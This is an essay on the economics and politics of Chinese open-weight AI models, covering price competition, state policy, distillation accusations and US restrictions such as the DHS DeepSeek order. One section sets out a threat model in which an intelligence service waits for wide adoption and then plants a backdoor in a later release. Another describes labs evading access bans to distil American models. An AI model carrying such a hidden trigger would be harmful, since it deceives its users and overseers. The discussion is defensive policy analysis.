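China could gain a great deal from Qwen, Kimi and GLM even if it never used them to spy. Cheap models that nearly match American ones limit what OpenAI and Anthropic can charge, and those companies need the revenue to pay for computing. Developers who build on Chinese models may later buy Chinese cloud services and chips too. On this account, Beijing has more to gain from breaking American dominance of AI than from spying through the models. *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?* (2026), from the Indian think tank Takshashila Institution, lists five reasons for releasing the models, including undermining American labs' revenue, gaining prestige and selling cloud infrastructure.

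Some of these effects are already visible. It is harder to show that the Chinese state planned them.

### How a free model lowers prices

OpenAI and Anthropic spend heavily on data centres and training, and hope to earn the money back by charging for access. In the Brookings Institution podcast *Why Washington fears China’s open-source AI*, Chan (2026) argues that Chinese models threaten this plan because they offer about 90% of the capability at a fraction of the cost. The 90% figure is a rough impression, and the remaining gap matters more to a law firm than to a shop that uses a chatbot.

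Open-weight models put more pressure on prices than a cheap closed model would. Once Moonshot publishes a model, other companies can run it and sell access. They didn't pay to train it, so they only have to cover their chips, electricity and staff. If one of them charges much more than that, customers can get the same model elsewhere. An American company with a closed model of similar quality then has to compete with prices close to the cost of running such a model.

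Luong compares two models that both scored 47 on a combined index of benchmarks in January 2026. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 cost $1.20 per million tokens and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 cost $4.81, assuming three tokens of input for every token of output. A company whose support chatbot processes 10 billion tokens a month would pay $12,000 a month for Kimi or $48,100 for GPT-5.2, a difference of about $433,000 a year. Newer models have replaced both, but the gap had not closed by the summer, when GLM-5.2 cost a sixth as much to run as GPT-5.5 in early benchmarks.

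A model with a lower price per token can still cost more to use, because it may need far more tokens to finish the same job. In its 2025 evaluation, CAISI found that DeepSeek's models cost more to use than American ones.

For OpenAI, the trouble with matching Kimi's price is that it has to recover the cost of training from whatever is left after running the model. The number of tokens it must sell to do so is

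$$N = \frac{F}{p-c}$$

Here *F* is the cost of training, *p* is the price per million tokens, *c* is the cost of running the model per million tokens, and *N* is in millions of tokens. Suppose training costs $1 billion and running the model costs $1 per million tokens. At $4.81, the company recovers its costs after selling about 262 trillion tokens. At $1.20, it has to sell 5,000 trillion, or 19 times as many. Both costs are invented, and the ratio depends heavily on the running cost. If running the model cost 50 cents instead, the company would have to sell about six times as many tokens at $1.20 as at $4.81.

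American companies can avoid much of the pressure from free models by selling something better, and customers still pay more for the best models when the work is valuable. But free models tend to catch up within months. A closed model that was worth a high price in January may have a free equivalent by August, so its developer has less time to earn back what it spent.

Lower prices have so far shown little sign of reducing American spending on computing. Luong cites estimates that Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Google spent at least $350 billion on AI capital investment in 2025 and would spend more than $400 billion in 2026. China's big cloud providers spent less than $40 billion in 2025 by the same estimates, though another put the Chinese total at up to $98 billion. The four American giants can pay for data centres with income from advertising, software and shopping. OpenAI and Anthropic depend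 much more on selling AI and on investors who expect them to sell more of it, so a long price war would hurt them first.

Much of the revenue that the leading American labs lose stays in the United States. When Airbnb pays less for customer service or Cursor builds a coding model on Kimi, American companies keep the savings. Graylin, in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, argues that Chinese labs could end up as "subsidiary development arms" for American companies, because the labs publish most of what they learn. Graylin has spent 35 years helping American companies build technology businesses in China and wants Washington to relax its controls, but the point is sound. A price war could weaken the leading American labs while benefiting most other American businesses.

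### From free models to standards, clouds and chips

Most new derivative models on Hugging Face start from a Chinese model. Luong thinks this helps Chinese developers improve faster, because they can build on one another's work. ByteDance, for example, fine-tuned one of Alibaba's models to caption videos, and the result became the most downloaded model on Hugging Face in late 2025.

Luong describes a second feedback loop inside China. A factory in Guangdong can run a small open model to inspect its products with cameras, which produce data that nobody could collect from the internet. Developers can use this data to train better models for other factories. The loop isn't running smoothly yet. Tang Jie, a co-founder of Z.ai, complained in 2025 that China's good data was "fragmented and scattered".

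Foreign users contribute less to these loops than people often assume. A self-hosted copy of Qwen in Ohio sends nothing to Alibaba, and Graylin points out that Chinese labs can't track in detail how people use their open models. The labs learn from foreign users mainly through the derivatives and research those users choose to publish.

Some Chinese thinkers hope that technical standards will spread along with the models. In *China's AI Gambit*, a translated essay from June 2025, the robotics researcher Liu Shaoshan urges China to copy the way the United States spread TCP/IP, the rules computers use to exchange data over the internet. The comparison is imperfect because a company can replace Qwen without anyone else having to change, while a computer that abandons TCP/IP can no longer exchange data with the others. Sharma writes that moving a Chinese model to American chips takes days, so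 no Chinese model is a standard yet.

Cloud sales are further along. According to Sharma, Alibaba uses Qwen to draw customers to Alibaba Cloud, whose AI revenue helps justify about $17 billion a year in infrastructure spending. Moonshot's revenue from its paid API has reportedly tripled since the company released Kimi K3. Many customers would evidently rather pay Moonshot than buy the machines needed to run a model with trillions of parameters.

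The most ambitious part of the account is the hope that customers who like a Chinese model will buy the Chinese chips that run it best. In August 2025 DeepSeek released a model in a number format that it said it had designed for the next generation of Chinese chips. Sharma reports that eight Chinese chip makers had DeepSeek's main model of spring 2026 running on their hardware the day it came out. Chan (2026) told the House select committee in April that Chinese policymakers want this kind of "full-stack" industry, from chips to applications.

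There is little evidence that free models lead to sales of Chinese chips abroad. Malaysia announced a national AI system in 2025 that ran DeepSeek on Huawei chips, but withdrew the announcement within a day under American pressure. Sharma also notes that African governments' AI projects rely heavily on American cloud services. An engineer in Milan who runs Qwen on Nvidia chips pays nothing to Chinese companies. China is short of advanced chips itself, so it may not have many to export for some time.

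### What Chinese policy documents call for

The Chinese government has favoured open-source AI since well before ChatGPT. The State Council, China's cabinet, made "open source and openness" one of the basic principles of its New Generation AI Development Plan of July 2017, which aimed to make the country the world's leading centre of AI innovation by 2030. The principle mostly concerned sharing tools and results among Chinese companies, universities and the military. The State Council couldn't have been thinking of giving away language models to undercut American ones, because the Google paper that made such models possible had come out only weeks earlier.

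Luong traces the idea through later plans, from the Five-Year Plan of 2021 to the AI+ Initiative of August 2025, in which the State Council set targets for using AI throughout the economy. Local governments in Beijing, Guangdong and Hangzhou have invested millions in open-source AI. Some Chinese regions have offered to cut cloud providers' electricity bills by up to half, and the government subsidises access to models that are already cheap.

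The House Committee on Homeland Security and its partner committee cite a State Council instruction to build an open-source ecosystem with "international influence" as evidence of a strategy to make the world dependent on China. The AI+ Initiative does call for open-source projects and development tools with international influence, but it also calls for universities to give students credit for contributing to open-source projects, which sounds more like industrial policy than a plan to make foreigners dependent. Chinese planners use the same phrase about scientific journals. The phrase shows that Beijing wants foreigners to use Chinese AI, but not what Beijing would do with the influence.

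Xi Jinping's speech in July 2026 is weaker evidence of a commitment to open-source AI than the headlines suggested. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, points out that the line about encouraging open source belonged to the first of four "views" on AI. In the second, Xi called for "security and controllability". Webster, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, sees an old pairing here, in which the Party insists on both development and security even when they conflict. *Will China Keep Its AI Models Open Source?*, from the Canadian think tank CIGI, finds no explicit commitment to open-source models in the speech.

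None of this policy language mentions pushing down American prices. Webster raises the possibility that Chinese leaders enjoy the damage to America's largest AI companies as a response to American chip controls. Luong thinks it is unclear whether China chose its open approach or adapted to a lack of chips.

### The phrase "high-stickiness ecosystem binding"

In the most incriminating passage of their report, the committees say researchers at "a state academy" described China's approach as a combination of "low-cost technology exports" and "high-stickiness ecosystem binding", meant to create lasting dependence. If that accurately reflects government thinking, it comes close to an admission. But the foreword, which quotes the phrases, doesn't identify the academy, the researchers or the document.

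The Chinese Academy of Sciences, the country's main state research academy, devoted part of the March 2025 issue of its *Bulletin* to open-source AI. In one article, *Discussion on open-source and closed-source technology models in era of artificial intelligence*, Zheng and Li (2025) describe "ecosystem binding" (*shengtai bangding*) as one way for open-source companies to make money. They cite MindSpore, Huawei's free software for building AI models, and write that shipments of Huawei's Ascend chips surged after the company made MindSpore open source.

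The committees quote a different passage. Zheng and Li write about companies earning money from free software, as the American company Red Hat does, and don't propose making foreign countries dependent. They argue that open standards prevent lock-in, and name reliance on a single supplier as a danger of closed models. Their MindSpore example also applies less to Qwen than it might seem to, because Huawei built MindSpore to work with its own chips, while Qwen runs well on Nvidia's.

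In the same issue, *Thoughts on AI innovation and open source development* (Wu, 2025) sums up DeepSeek's method in three steps: making up for weak hardware with better software, spreading through open source, and putting the ecosystem first. Wu describes what one company had already done and recommends that others learn from it.

A third article makes it hard to believe that China had a finished strategy at the time. In *Suggestions on building China's artificial intelligence open source innovation ecosystem*, Long, Liu and colleagues (2025) complain that China has no specific plan joining AI with open source and that existing policies are vague and poorly coordinated. They also point out that Chinese developers rely on American software and American sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face, that open models have no sustainable source of income, and that Chinese open-source communities have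 little influence abroad. Writing about two months after R1 shook the American stock market, they urge the government to draw up a proper plan.

The AI+ Initiative followed in August. The order of events suggests that Chinese companies succeeded with open models before the state embraced them. Interconnects' *On China's open source AI trajectory* gives a similar account. This is evidence against the view that the releases of 2024 and early 2025 were part of a state plan. The present policy could still be harmful, since a government can exploit an advantage it gained partly through luck.

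### Why the companies give their models away

Chinese AI companies had their own reasons to publish weights. Graylin writes that Alibaba wanted cloud customers, DeepSeek wanted to attract researchers, and MiniMax wanted developers to build on its models. DeepSeek was little known abroad before it released R1, which did more for its reputation than any advertising campaign could have. Webster adds that start-ups saw how much attention DeepSeek got and hoped open releases would bring them investors and staff too.

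A shortage of chips is another reason to publish a model's weights. A company without enough chips struggles to serve millions of users while it trains its next model. If it publishes the weights, users and cloud providers supply the computing power to run the model. The company loses some sales, but it may not have had the capacity to make them.

Publishing weights also gets around foreigners' distrust of Chinese servers. A German manufacturer that would never send its designs to DeepSeek may run DeepSeek's model on its own machines. The manufacturer pays nothing for the model, but its engineers become familiar with it and may use DeepSeek's paid service for less sensitive work.

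The companies earn money in different ways. By Graylin's figures, MiniMax gets about 70% of its revenue from selling access to foreigners, while Z.ai gets more than 60% from installing models on business customers' own machines. ByteDance keeps Doubao, its popular chatbot, closed. Meinhardt and colleagues note that many Chinese labs began by building on Llama, the open model of the American company Meta, so they were also following the custom of their field when they released weights.

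Alibaba withheld the weights of Qwen4-Max in November 2026, apparently because it now has a model worth charging for. That decision fits commercial motives better than a state campaign. If Beijing mainly wanted to force down American prices, it would want Alibaba to give away its strongest model. Graylin had reported earlier that the company was divided between spreading its models and protecting its revenue.

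The companies do not act entirely on their own, however. The House committees report that leading Chinese developers bear heavy losses with help from state investment funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidised computing. Without that help, some of them would probably have had to raise prices or close their models sooner. Graylin accepts that the state can steer the companies when it sees an important national interest at stake, and cites its recent push for some labs to adapt their models to Chinese chips before release. So even if the state did not start the free releases, it helps to fund them and could stop them.

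### Beijing considers limits on releases

In July 2026, the month of Xi's speech, Chinese officials were discussing whether to restrict foreign access to the country's best models. The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026) reported that Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai had attended the talks, which also covered tougher penalties for stealing AI technology. The hacking ability of Anthropic's Mythos had alarmed Chinese officials.

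The same skill in a Chinese model would be a problem for Beijing, because hackers could use a free model to attack Chinese banks as easily as South Korean ones. *China weighs open-weight AI’s security risks against national tech innovation strategy* (Shen, 2026) quotes Mark Witzke, a technology policy scholar at the University of California San Diego, as saying that China might decide such models were "too dangerous to be released".

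Webster also thinks cyberattacks could push Beijing towards tighter control. Webster doubts the common prediction that fear of dissidents will do so. Anyone trying to reach a large Chinese audience has to get through identity checks and surveillance whether or not AI helped write the message, and running the strongest models takes millions of dollars' worth of hardware. Beijing could have blocked DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 and didn't, so Webster infers that officials found the risks acceptable. In August 2026, Webster thought the government hadn't yet decided how to balance openness and control.

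In October, China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including language models and agents. The rules would cover putting a model that contains restricted technology on servers abroad, but would exempt access through a programming interface, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). Six days after the proposal, an account affiliated with state television announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration to release models openly and license them overseas, *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026) reported. It added that foreigners could also keep using Chinese websites and apps.

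China still allows developers to release models, but it wants a say in which ones. The proposed controls apply to weights and exempt hosted services. This doesn't fit well with the theory that Beijing gives models away to ruin American companies, because free weights are what lower American prices the most. A foreign company that couldn't download the next model but could still use it online would pay a Chinese developer and send its text to a Chinese server. That would suit a government that wanted revenue, and also one that wanted to read the text. The exemption has a more ordinary explanation too, which is that export controls exist to keep technology in the country, and the technology behind a hosted service stays in China.

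### Whether copying made the models cheap

American officials attribute the low prices partly to theft. In September 2026 the National Security Agency, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the FBI accused six Chinese companies (DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai) of "industrial-scale" distillation, meaning training their models on the outputs of American ones. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (NSA, CISA and FBI, 2026) calls distillation the core of these companies' AI development and says the Chinese government probably knew about it.

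Distillation saves money because good training examples are expensive to produce. A lab that wants its model to fix software bugs can pay programmers to write thousands of solutions, or let the model attempt the tasks repeatedly until it finds some. It's much cheaper to ask Claude and train on its answers. Those answers are even more useful for training if the lab can get Claude to show its reasoning.

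American companies forbid this and don't offer their services in China. According to the agencies, the Chinese labs got around both obstacles by buying premium subscriptions in bulk, sharing them among teams of developers, and sending requests through a grey market of middlemen known as "transfer stations". If one route was blocked, the software switched to another. The agencies accuse Moonshot of using a significant amount of data from Anthropic's Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, which then beat Fable 5 on a coding leaderboard.

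Some of the dates are inconsistent. The agencies say DeepSeek took data for R1 and V3 from a list of American models between late 2024 and mid-2025. The list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025, months after R1's release in January. These two models could have helped DeepSeek only with later versions, and Sonnet 4.5 falls entirely outside the stated period. The errors may reflect careless drafting rather than a false accusation, but they make it harder to judge how much distillation contributed to R1, the model that caused the original shock.

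The agencies also call DeepSeek's well-known $5.6 million training cost misleading because it leaves out the value of the distilled data. DeepSeek had presented the figure as the cost of V3's final training run only, excluding earlier research.

Others had already disputed that copying explains the Chinese labs' success. Graylin replies that most labs, including American ones, distil from one another, and that researchers in China now publish more than 40% of the world's AI papers. The number of papers shows that Chinese labs have talented people, but not that they built their models without using Claude's answers. In July, Chan made the stronger argument that distillation alone could hardly explain how close Kimi K3 came to the best American models.

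Sequoia Capital takes a middle position that fits the numbers best. It credits Chinese labs with good researchers and strong base models, and thinks distillation shortens the expensive final stage of turning a good base model into one near the frontier. The agencies speak of billions of tokens. Alibaba trained Qwen3-Max on 36 trillion, so even 10 billion distilled tokens would be only about 0.03% as many. Such a small share can't account for most of a model's knowledge, but it could have improved the model's reasoning and tool use a lot, because developers teach those skills late in training with relatively few examples.

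Distillation also explains less about prices than the accusation implies. It cuts the cost of training, but the price of a token depends heavily on the cost of running the model. Kimi K2.5 is cheap to run partly because it uses only 32 billion of its trillion parameters for each token. An American host that downloads the model has no training costs to recover, however much Moonshot spent.

If the Chinese labs do depend heavily on distillation, they need American companies to keep producing better models to learn from. A price war that left OpenAI and Anthropic without the money to develop those models would also hold back Moonshot and DeepSeek.

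### What leverage dependence would give China

China couldn't punish a country whose companies rely on Moonshot's Kimi models by switching them off. Downloaded weights keep working without Moonshot's help, and a licence change next year wouldn't alter the terms of a model released this year. Ethiopia was in a much weaker position with its telephone network, which needed parts, repairs and expansion from somebody who knew the equipment. In 2006 the country took $1.5 billion of Chinese credit to have ZTE, a Chinese equipment maker, build the network, and it later had to split a follow-on contract between ZTE and Huawei to recover some bargaining power.

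Sharma and Sequoia both say the leverage comes from control over the next release. If Chinese labs stopped publishing, Sequoia writes, existing products would keep working but would "fall behind". A bank that runs a model six months behind the American frontier would be about 18 months behind after a year without releases, unless it found another supplier. The delay would matter for finding flaws in the bank's software, since criminals would have newer models, though it might not matter for sorting customers' emails.

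Open release is a poor way to put pressure on other countries, though. Once the weights are on Hugging Face, China can't keep them from Australia while letting Indonesia have them. To favour some countries over others, it would have to stop publishing the weights and license each model separately, as the proposed export controls might allow. But the models would then be much less attractive, because countries choose open weights for the assurance that nobody can take them away.

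A cut-off would also help China's rivals, because American and European developers would immediately gain customers. Graylin argues that American chip controls have sped up the development of Chinese chips, and Chinese limits on models would probably do the same for open models elsewhere. Beijing may gain more from threatening to stop releases than from stopping them, and the threat would work best on countries with no good alternative.

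Tighter licences are a more likely way to profit from dependence, and Moonshot has already begun to introduce them. Kimi K3's licence requires large hosting businesses to negotiate a separate agreement. Moonshot can use this clause to claim a share of a host's income or stop a host from undercutting Moonshot's own service, which would weaken the downward pressure on prices. The House committees see such terms as the start of a "monetization phase". This is a familiar commercial pattern, and Sharma notes that Meta's Llama licence also has a restrictive commercial clause. A company using Qwen3 can ignore tighter licences on other models for as long as Qwen3 meets its needs.

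Sharma, Sequoia and Chan worry about different people, and Sharma mainly about those in poorer countries. Sharma considers the weights the least troubling part of what China offers these countries. Sharma calls their dependence shallow today, but sees a danger that the chips, cloud contracts and trained engineers around the weights will make it too expensive to leave. Huawei, for example, has promised to train 300,000 people in Pakistan and 150,000 in sub-Saharan Africa. *Why China's Open Source Message Wins*, from the Washington think tank CEPA, gives much the same warning.

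Sequoia is thinking of Western start-ups and AI labs, which use each new Chinese model to build products and train their own models. America is partly responsible for this dependence, because OpenAI and Anthropic prohibit Western labs from training on their models' outputs, while Kimi's outputs can legally be used this way. Sequoia wants American labs to sell such rights to approved companies. It invests in start-ups that would benefit, but the gap it has found is real, and Washington or the labs could close it without restricting Chinese models.

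Chan is more concerned with the American labs' income and compares them to American carmakers and electronics companies that lost ground to cheaper Chinese rivals. This danger depends the least on Beijing of the three, because Chinese labs only have to keep publishing good models. China doesn't have to cut anybody off or sell chips abroad. It is also the only one of the three with evidence so far, namely much lower prices and American customers who have switched.

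### Whether a market strategy rules out spying

A hosted service can get China both customers and secrets, though people often talk as if China must be after one or the other. Each foreign company that pays for Moonshot's service adds to Moonshot's income. It also adds to the contracts and source code that Chinese agencies could ask to see, without Moonshot having to build anything for them.

CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, argues that wide adoption of Chinese models gives the Communist Party leverage and Chinese intelligence more openings "even when no one in Beijing lifts a finger". As more companies run a model, an ordinary flaw in it becomes more useful to hackers. This is equally true of American models, but Chinese agencies have a better chance of learning about a Chinese model's flaws first.

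Planting backdoors in downloadable weights to spy on users would conflict with the aim of gaining market power, because it would risk the trust that leads people to adopt the models. But a backdoor is also more valuable in a popular model, because a spy gains nothing from a model that no targets use. An intelligence service might therefore wait until enough targets depended on the models before planting one.

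It would then have to put a backdoor in a new release and wait for users to upgrade. Sharma and Sequoia see the habit of upgrading as a source of commercial leverage, and the same habit would spread the backdoor. Companies that examined their first Chinese model carefully may approve the fifth with little scrutiny, particularly if the first four caused no trouble.

A clean record today doesn't show what China will do later, because a state that wanted only customers and a state that planned to spy on them eventually would both keep the early models clean. A bank that tests each new release as if it came from an unknown supplier, and runs it without internet access, would be much less likely to be harmed by a later backdoor and would still keep nearly all of the price savings.

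## What governments have done and which fear each measure answers

A careful bank can test and isolate a Chinese model on its own, but many companies won't bother, and governments have begun to act. Most of the rules in force keep DeepSeek off government computers, mainly so that officials don't send it sensitive text. Few rules address backdoors, and most measures aimed at China's market share are still proposals.

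### The American order against DeepSeek

In summer 2026 Markwayne Mullin, the US Secretary of Homeland Security, ordered federal civilian agencies to stop buying products from DeepSeek and its affiliates and to remove any they already had. The order is dated July 24 on its cover, but the department did not publish it in the Federal Register until October 20, according to EconoTimes' *DHS Order Extends DeepSeek Restrictions to Third-Party Products* (2026). Johnson's *DHS to ban DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies* (2026) dates Mullin's letter to June 26. Agencies had 60 days to request an exception. Counted from July 24, that period ended four weeks before most suppliers could have heard of the order.

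Mullin's reasons mostly concern DeepSeek's hosted service. DeepSeek's servers are in China, Chinese law gives the state wide access to them, and officials' prompts "could produce actionable intelligence" about Americans or government programmes. Only one reason concerns the models themselves, which Mullin wrote "may contain malware or other security vulnerabilities". The footnotes cite DeepSeek's privacy policy, a House committee report and NowSecure's tests of the iPhone app, according to Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026). These sources are decent evidence for banning the app but weak evidence against the weights, since NowSecure recommended self-hosting as safer and Protect AI had found no vulnerabilities in the official R1 weights.

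The order therefore addresses the fear about data flows, but only for DeepSeek. Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai are subject to the same Chinese laws, yet an agency could switch from DeepSeek's service to one of theirs without breaking the order.

The order is much broader in another respect, because it covers "third-party products and services developed using DeepSeek implementations", a phrase it doesn't define. In October DeepSeek released DeepInfer, free software for running AI models. In *DeepSeek Dials Up the Pressure on OpenAI and Anthropic*, Wright (2026) expected it to draw more American businesses to Chinese models. It's unclear whether the order would apply if an American company used DeepInfer to run an American model. The table lists this and other possible meanings of the phrase.

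| Possible meaning | Does text reach DeepSeek? | Could DeepSeek have planted a backdoor? |
|---|---|---|
| App that sends requests to DeepSeek's own service | Yes | Yes |
| App that runs DeepSeek's weights on an American cloud | No | Yes |
| Model that another company fine-tuned from DeepSeek's weights | No | Yes, though fine-tuning may weaken it |
| Separate model trained on DeepSeek's answers | No | Only through those answers |
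| American model running on DeepInfer | Only if DeepInfer sends it | Not in the weights, and anyone can read DeepInfer's code |
| Ordinary software that a programmer wrote with DeepSeek's help | Not once the software is finished | Only as a flaw in the code |

Mullin's main argument applies to the top row. A strict reader might also apply the order to the bottom row, but then a supplier would have to find out whether any of its programmers had ever asked DeepSeek for help. Even on a narrower reading, Udinmwen expects agencies to have trouble tracking products that other companies built on DeepSeek (*DHS orders federal agencies to eliminate DeepSeek from their systems*, 2026). The broad wording might help a little with backdoors, because it seems to cover models derived from DeepSeek, in which a trigger could survive. But a supplier could comply by switching to Qwen, and an inspector would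 know no more about Qwen's training data than about DeepSeek's.

A Senate bill defines what it bans more clearly. It would make executive agencies remove the DeepSeek application and any successor application or service from High Flyer, the hedge fund behind DeepSeek, according to Congress Docket's *A bill to prohibit the use of DeepSeek by the executive agencies*. That would stop the flow of data without requiring anyone to trace which models a model was built from, though it would probably not cover DeepSeek's weights hosted on an American cloud.

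China objected on the day the notice came out. Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026) quotes the commerce ministry as calling the order discriminatory and promising "all necessary measures" to protect Chinese companies. The ministry also asked Washington to use the two countries' new AI dialogue. It said Chinese companies follow the laws of the countries they operate in, which doesn't answer Mullin's point about what Chinese law lets Chinese agencies demand. Three months earlier, Beijing had made much the same complaint as Mullin, about Anthropic's Claude Code.

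### Other bans on government computers

The order exempts national security systems, but Congress had already addressed some of those. AGORA's *Prohibition on Use of DeepSeek on Intelligence Community Systems* reproduces a section that requires the Director of National Intelligence to set rules for removing DeepSeek from the intelligence agencies' national security systems, including those that contractors run. Bot Mutiny reported that a law of this kind passed in December 2025.

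American states moved much faster. Texas banned DeepSeek from government devices on January 31, 2025, less than two weeks after the release of R1, and New York and Virginia followed in February. The governors worried about the Chinese government harvesting data through an app on an official's phone. These bans are easy to impose and sensible for that purpose. They don't affect private companies or residents, and a state agency could still buy software from a company that runs a Chinese model on its own servers.

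Australia, Taiwan and South Korea restricted DeepSeek on government computers within a few weeks of each other. South Korea acted over data collection and possible leaks, according to The Korea Times' *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026). Taiwan, which has more reason than most to fear Chinese spying, applied its restrictions to operators of critical infrastructure too. Italy's order went further because it protects ordinary users as well as officials.

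The Czech cybersecurity agency distinguished most carefully between DeepSeek's online services and open models run locally. In July 2025 it warned against DeepSeek's apps, website and API, and the government then barred them from public administration. The warning excluded open models that run locally without contacting DeepSeek's servers, provided that others can inspect the code. The Czech approach fits the evidence on data flows better than the American order does. It does not protect against a backdoor trained into a model, but neither country had public evidence of one.

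### The House inquiry

The two House committees investigated private companies, which these bans do not cover. The inquiry began on April 29, 2026, with letters to Airbnb and Anysphere. Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, had attracted attention the previous October by saying the company was "relying a lot" on Qwen, according to the Washington Examiner's *House GOP launches investigation into Airbnb over use of Chinese AI models* (2026). Nextgov's *House panels probe Airbnb, Anysphere over use of Chinese AI models* (2026) reported that the committees asked which models the companies used, why they had chosen them and what contact they had with the Chinese developers. DoorDash received a letter in July.

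The two Republican chairmen, John Moolenaar and Andrew Garbarino, seem to have made up their minds early. On the day they announced the inquiry, they said the companies' choices "threaten critical infrastructure Americans use every day" (House Select Committee on China, *Chairmen Moolenaar, Garbarino Announce Joint Investigation into Airbnb, Anysphere*, 2026). Airbnb's customer service does not appear to run any critical infrastructure. The letter to DoorDash was more balanced. In it, the chairmen accept that companies may choose Chinese models for their abilities, lower cost and ease of customisation (House Select Committee on China, *House Committees Investigate DoorDash’s Use of Chinese AI*, 2026).

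The inquiry's report came out on November 20. Smalley (2026), in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, writes that the three companies had used the models for customer assistance, coding and taking inventory. The inquiry's five findings include a cautious one on hidden behaviour, that the models' behaviour and security "can differ in ways ordinary evaluations may not detect". That is true, and would be true of American models as well. Smalley's account of the report doesn't mention any backdoor being found.

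The report also has a classified annex, and the committees received classified briefings, so they may know more than they have published. Outsiders can't give secret evidence much weight without some idea of what it is. If the committees knew of a working backdoor in a model that Airbnb uses, they would have a strong reason to warn Airbnb's customers, even if they had to hide how they knew.

The committees are more definite about dependence. They announced the House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026) with a subtitle accusing China of trying to get American companies "addicted" to its models. They compare the models to network equipment from Huawei and ZTE. In 2012 another House committee warned that this equipment was dangerous, but small rural carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and worked well. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove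 and replace it.

The comparison is only partly convincing. The $5 billion went to about 125 carriers, roughly $40 million each, because crews had to take equipment off towers and install new radios. A company that drops Qwen has to choose another model, redo any fine-tuning and retest its product. The House Committee on Homeland Security and its partner committee say this can take months. That is expensive for a startup but costs far less than rebuilding a phone network, and the main cost afterward is a higher bill.

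The committees are right that models are harder to find than radios. An inspector can see a Huawei antenna on a tower but not Kimi inside a coding tool. The better lesson from Huawei is probably to keep track of where the models are, so that a company can remove one quickly if somebody finds a real problem.

Several of the report's 12 recommendations follow this lesson. One is an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models and other components in a product. If Anysphere supplied one, a hospital buying software could ask whether the software's programmers had used a Kimi-based tool. The hospital could use the list to work out where to look after someone else found a backdoor, but the list itself would not reveal one. It also works only if suppliers are honest and know what their products contain. Hodge (2026), in *Fears grow over companies’ use of cheaper, potentially dangerous Chinese AI*,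 reports that regulators worry about companies unwittingly adopting Chinese AI through open-source software.

The committees also want to bar Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. This is one of the few proposals that make most sense as a precaution against backdoors. The trust argument is weakest for targets like these. The ban would be easier to defend if it covered software that controls a power grid but not a chatbot that answers questions about bills.

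Another recommendation, to evaluate Chinese models systematically, would help mostly with weak security. CAISI's tests have shown that GLM-5.2 resists hijacking much better than older DeepSeek models, a difference that a rule based on nationality would ignore. The committees' call for an American open-weight initiative is aimed at China's market power. The initiative would also reduce the other risks for companies that switched, and it's the only one of these proposals that gives adopters something they want.

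### Sanctions, disclosure and a general ban

American officials have repeatedly considered harsher measures and then held back. In June 2026 the government delayed adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese companies to the Entity List to avoid worsening relations with Beijing, according to Newsquawk's *US delays blacklisting China's DeepSeek and over 100 Chinese firms* (2026). Zhou's *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (2026) reported that by mid-October the government had still not listed any company for distillation.

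The Entity List restricts American exports to a listed laboratory, not Americans' use of its models, although *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026) describes a listing as a way to block American access to a laboratory's technology. Zhipu was already on the list when Hugging Face used a copy of GLM-5.2 to investigate a break-in on its own systems. Listing DeepSeek could make it harder for the company to get chips and cloud services, and could frighten cautious American customers. It would not remove copies already downloaded or make them safer, so it answers the fear of market power and does very little about spying.

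To keep Americans from using the models, the Commerce Department would more likely need its separate powers over foreign information technology, which it used against Kaspersky in 2024. Congress could also pass a law. In January 2025, Senator Josh Hawley proposed a bill that would have banned imports of Chinese AI technology, with prison sentences of up to 20 years for deliberate violations. The bill was so broad that people asked whether someone could go to prison for downloading DeepSeek. A general ban would address every fear to some extent, but it would treat a student who runs Qwen on a laptop the same as a weapons maker that sends designs to Beijing. It would also be hard to enforce because people have already copied the files many times.

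In July 2026 officials were considering milder pressure, including limits on government purchases and warnings about cybersecurity. *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026) reports that by November the Treasury and the White House science office had also discussed a rule that would make American companies disclose on their websites that they use Chinese models. The aim was to discourage use without a ban that might anger industry or Beijing. It wasn't clear whether the plan had much support.

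Requiring companies to disclose their use of Chinese models would mainly reduce China's market share, by embarrassing companies into switching. It could help customers too, if companies had to disclose who runs the model. A guest who reads that Airbnb uses Qwen still doesn't know whether a complaint goes to a server in Virginia or Beijing, which matters more for privacy than Qwen's origin. The rule would also miss companies that don't know which model they use.

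Some members of Congress would rather compete with Chinese models, an approach people can support without believing that the models spy. A bill that advanced in September 2026 would promote American open-weight models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). Two senior House Republicans have also urged President Trump to support cheap American models, warning that China's growing dominance threatens the country's economic security (The Jerusalem Post, *US Republicans urge Donald Trump to boost AI to counter China models*).

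### Who gains from restrictions and who gains from free weights

American developers of closed models would profit most from a ban. At January 2026 prices, each trillion tokens that moved from Kimi K2.5 to OpenAI's GPT-5.2 would bring in $4.8 million in sales, and customers would pay $3.6 million more than they had for Kimi. OpenAI has openly asked for restrictions. In a March 2025 submission to the White House, it compared DeepSeek to Huawei, warned that Beijing could force DeepSeek to manipulate its models, and suggested that allied countries ban Chinese models that create privacy and security risks.

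Anthropic has pushed hardest for controls on chips. In an essay soon after R1's release, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued for stricter limits on chip sales to China and wrote that DeepSeek's researchers were not themselves the adversary. Those limits would slow Anthropic's Chinese competitors, but Amodei also makes a security argument that doesn't depend on backdoors. He argues that a government with the most powerful AI could use it to dominate others militarily.

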